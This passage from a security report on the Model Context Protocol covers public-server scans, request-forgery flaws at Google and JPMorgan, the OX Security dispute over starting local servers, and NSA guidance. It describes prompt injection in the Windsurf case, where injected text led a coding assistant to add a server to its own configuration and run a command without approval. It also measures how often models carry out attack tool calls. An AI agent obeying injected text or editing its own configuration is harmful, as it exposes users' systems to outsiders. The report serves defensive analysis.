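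| Warning in the tool description | No reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general one, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the model more cautious. The benchmark contains only attacks, so a model that refused every call would get a perfect score. A company would need to know how many legitimate calls the model also refuses.

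SpellSmith's larger limitation is that it protects a server only from callers that use SpellSmith. If the server is on the public internet and doesn't require a login, an attacker can send it a `tools/call` message directly, without going through a model that might refuse. Repairing the server's code protects against both direct attacks and those that go through a model.

### Two scans of public servers

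In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could contact. They sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no authentication, 29.00 per cent used a fixed token or key, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth.

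Two months later, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported a smaller scan that also tested how servers behaved. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package libraries and server directories, and confirmed 640 servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla tested 414 of them with a program that looks for flaws such as injection and request forgery, and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth.

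The figures of 40.55 and 91.8 per cent don't conflict, because a server can lack OAuth and still require a key. The comparable figure for the larger survey combines the servers that use fixed tokens or keys with those that have no authentication.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 tested |
| No credential needed | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 in one scan |

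Padilla found a higher share of servers without OAuth but a lower share with no credential at all. The paper's discussion confuses the two when it describes 91.8 per cent, the share without OAuth, as the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without logging in, which also pushed up the share without OAuth. This excluded servers that followed MCP's login sequence by refusing a first request without a token. The 91.8 per cent figure therefore describes the servers tested, but not public MCP servers in general.

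### What the scans found on open servers

Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the servers with no authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations without obviously sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could access more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a login. The count relied on the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and the tests sent at most harmless commands. Some of the tools may run in disposable sandboxes, where an attacker could do little damage. Operators should still require a login, because an attacker can misuse such a tool without exploiting a programming flaw.

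Padilla's 68 reported flaws are better evidence than the scanner's raw counts, because Padilla checked each one by hand. The scanner flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for request forgery, but nobody has measured its false-alarm rate. These flaws can be hard to confirm from outside. In one published case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla directed it to an internal cloud address, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the cloud's credential service. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it could equally mean that nothing answered.

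OAuth doesn't guarantee security. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one login flaw in every one. Their tests required servers that supported dynamic client registration, so the result may not apply to the rest of the 2,428 servers with OAuth.

### Servers that disappear, and servers nobody can count

Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6 per cent) didn't respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla mentions developers' laptops and temporary test deployments as likely explanations, and takes the result as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review. The scans can't show whether anyone reviewed a server, and some servers may only have been restarting or temporarily offline.

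The servers rated most dangerous stayed online longer. Only nine of the 41 (22 per cent) were gone after three days, so deployers shouldn't assume that risky experiments will soon be taken offline.

Neither scan could find servers inside company networks or local servers such as the file server, and local servers may be the majority. The scans also count a forgotten demonstration the same as a service with a million users. Their server counts contain some errors too. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of their OAuth servers more closely, they removed 387 as duplicates and another 32 because they didn't require authentication.

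Both scans predate the release of the stateless revision and used the old handshake to recognise servers. A repeat scan using the same method will miss servers that accept only the new revision, and its results could make upgraded servers look as if they had disappeared.

Padilla puts much of the blame on software defaults. MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, and developers who put a server online have to add authentication themselves. Padilla recommends that SDKs turn on OAuth for every HTTP server unless the developer explicitly turns it off. The developer of a public documentation server would have to change one extra setting, but this default might have kept the customer database from being exposed.

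### The same request-forgery flaw at five organisations

In October 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that five organisations had fixed request-forgery flaws in their MCP servers: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported all of the flaws.

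Google's server connects AI applications to databases. It didn't check which network addresses its requests went to, and it followed redirects too freely, so someone who controlled part of a tool's argument could make it send requests to internal systems. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google added lists of permitted and blocked addresses and a defence against DNS rebinding.

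JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One accepted only approved websites, while the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes introduced the flaw.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared neither code nor an owner would make the same mistake. The five reports fit the prediction. But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and readers can't tell how common it is without knowing how many servers were free of it. The flaw is also not unique to MCP. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a security company's account of similar cases, including one at Microsoft, calls request forgery an old web vulnerability "in new packaging".

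The fault in the Google and JPMorgan cases lies mainly in the servers. JPMorgan's developers had put the right check in one of their two tools. MCP didn't require either server to fetch an arbitrary address, and both organisations fixed the problem without changing the protocol.

The protocol's documentation could still help more. The Model Context Protocol guidance on request forgery covers only clients that fetch addresses during login, not servers that fetch addresses from tool arguments, as happened here. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the same researcher, overstates the problem by saying that the specification has no binding security requirements. The specification does have capitalised rules on validating inputs and controlling access, but they are too general to show a developer how to fetch a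 web page safely.

Fetching a URL safely is hard because a harmless-looking name may point to an internal machine, a permitted page may redirect to one, and a name may point somewhere else after it is checked but before the server connects. The guidance for clients advises against writing address checks by hand and suggests sending requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. This advice would also suit servers. An SDK could include a ready-made function for safe fetching, and a company that runs a server can add such a proxy without waiting for the developer.

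### The dispute over starting local servers

The coding assistant starts the file server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this part of MCP a critical design flaw. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the official SDKs pass the configured command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command starts something else, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

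OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says every developer who builds on the SDKs inherits the flaw. OX ran commands on six live services and lists vulnerabilities in ten products. Anthropic declined its request to change the SDKs. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes the reply, Anthropic called the behavior an explicit part of how local servers work and wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic also described checking the input as the developer's responsibility.

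Starting a program is the purpose of this function. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone other than the computer's owner choose the program, which happened in different ways in OX's main examples:

| Product | How an outsider could choose the command | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | Its web page offered only remote servers, but the service behind it also accepted commands from logged-in users | A check in the service itself |
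| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach a copy could change its server settings; OX found 915 copies on the public internet | A login, and keeping a tool intended for local use off the internet |
| Flowise | It allowed only certain programs, but one of them could run other commands | Limits on the arguments as well as the program |
| Windsurf | Injected text led the coding assistant to add a server to its own configuration, and the command ran without further approval | Approval by the user before any new command runs |

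All four faults are in applications or their deployment. The ten vulnerabilities on OX's list are also in separate products, not in the protocol or an official SDK.

OX's figures also don't measure how many systems are vulnerable. The 150 million downloads include software that runs only commands its owner chose. A public server that only answers tool calls over HTTP has no reason to start local programs, so using an official SDK doesn't make it vulnerable. To support its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, OX would have to show that outsiders could choose the command on each one.

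Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is consistent with Anthropic's position. It states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", since a malicious local server can run any code once the host has started it. That is a good reason not to expect the SDK to sandbox the server, but it leaves open how much the SDK should help developers control which program starts.

OX has a better case on that question. A form for adding a server looks like a connection setting, and a web developer may not realise that it lets visitors run commands. OX proposed that developers either choose from a fixed list of commands or set an option that acknowledges the danger. The option would be easy to add and would make the risk obvious to anyone reviewing the code. A fixed list would suit a web service with a few known servers, but not a general-purpose assistant whose users add their own. The Flowise case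 shows that the list would have to fix each command's arguments as well as the program's name.

The existing rules also leave a gap, because the requirement to show the exact command and get approval covers only one-click installation. In the Windsurf case, the assistant edited the configuration file, so nobody clicked to install anything. A host should ask for approval before running any new command, however it got into the configuration, and should prevent the model from editing that file unnoticed.

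### What the NSA advises deployers

The US National Security Agency published its guidance in May 2026, after the OX dispute and before the stateless revision. It attributes the risks both to MCP's design, which it calls flexible and underspecified, and to developers, who can put a server online without understanding the consequences. It gives the example of a weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later reuses for sensitive data. A company should therefore review a server again when its purpose changes, even if the code stays the same.

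The agency recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, because developers have abandoned many popular ones. Companies that audit code should apply their strictest review to MCP servers, especially new ones. Such a review would help with the 12 unfixed flaws in Shi and colleagues' dataset, since a company that has read the code can repair it or decide not to use it.

The NSA also advises running servers locally where possible and listing approved ones in an internal registry. A company that runs its own copy controls when the code changes and can keep it off the public internet. But a local copy that runs with a developer's full permissions could do more damage than a remote service. Running servers locally is therefore safest when companies also follow the NSA's recommendation to separate sensitive data and define clear boundaries between systems. They can do much of this with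 ordinary tools such as containers, firewalls and proxies. Running the file server in a container with access only to the project folder would limit the harm from path traversal or command injection, even if nobody had found the flaw yet.

MCP leaves the details of logging to developers, and the NSA warns that many keep few records or none. It wants logs that let an investigator follow a series of actions across sessions, with alerts for malformed requests and failed authorization. Logging only tool names wouldn't be enough to investigate a request-forgery attack, because the evidence is in the address the model supplied. He et al. recommend logging every argument in full. Those logs will also contain private text and perhaps passwords, so a company that keeps them needs to restrict access and delete them after a set time.
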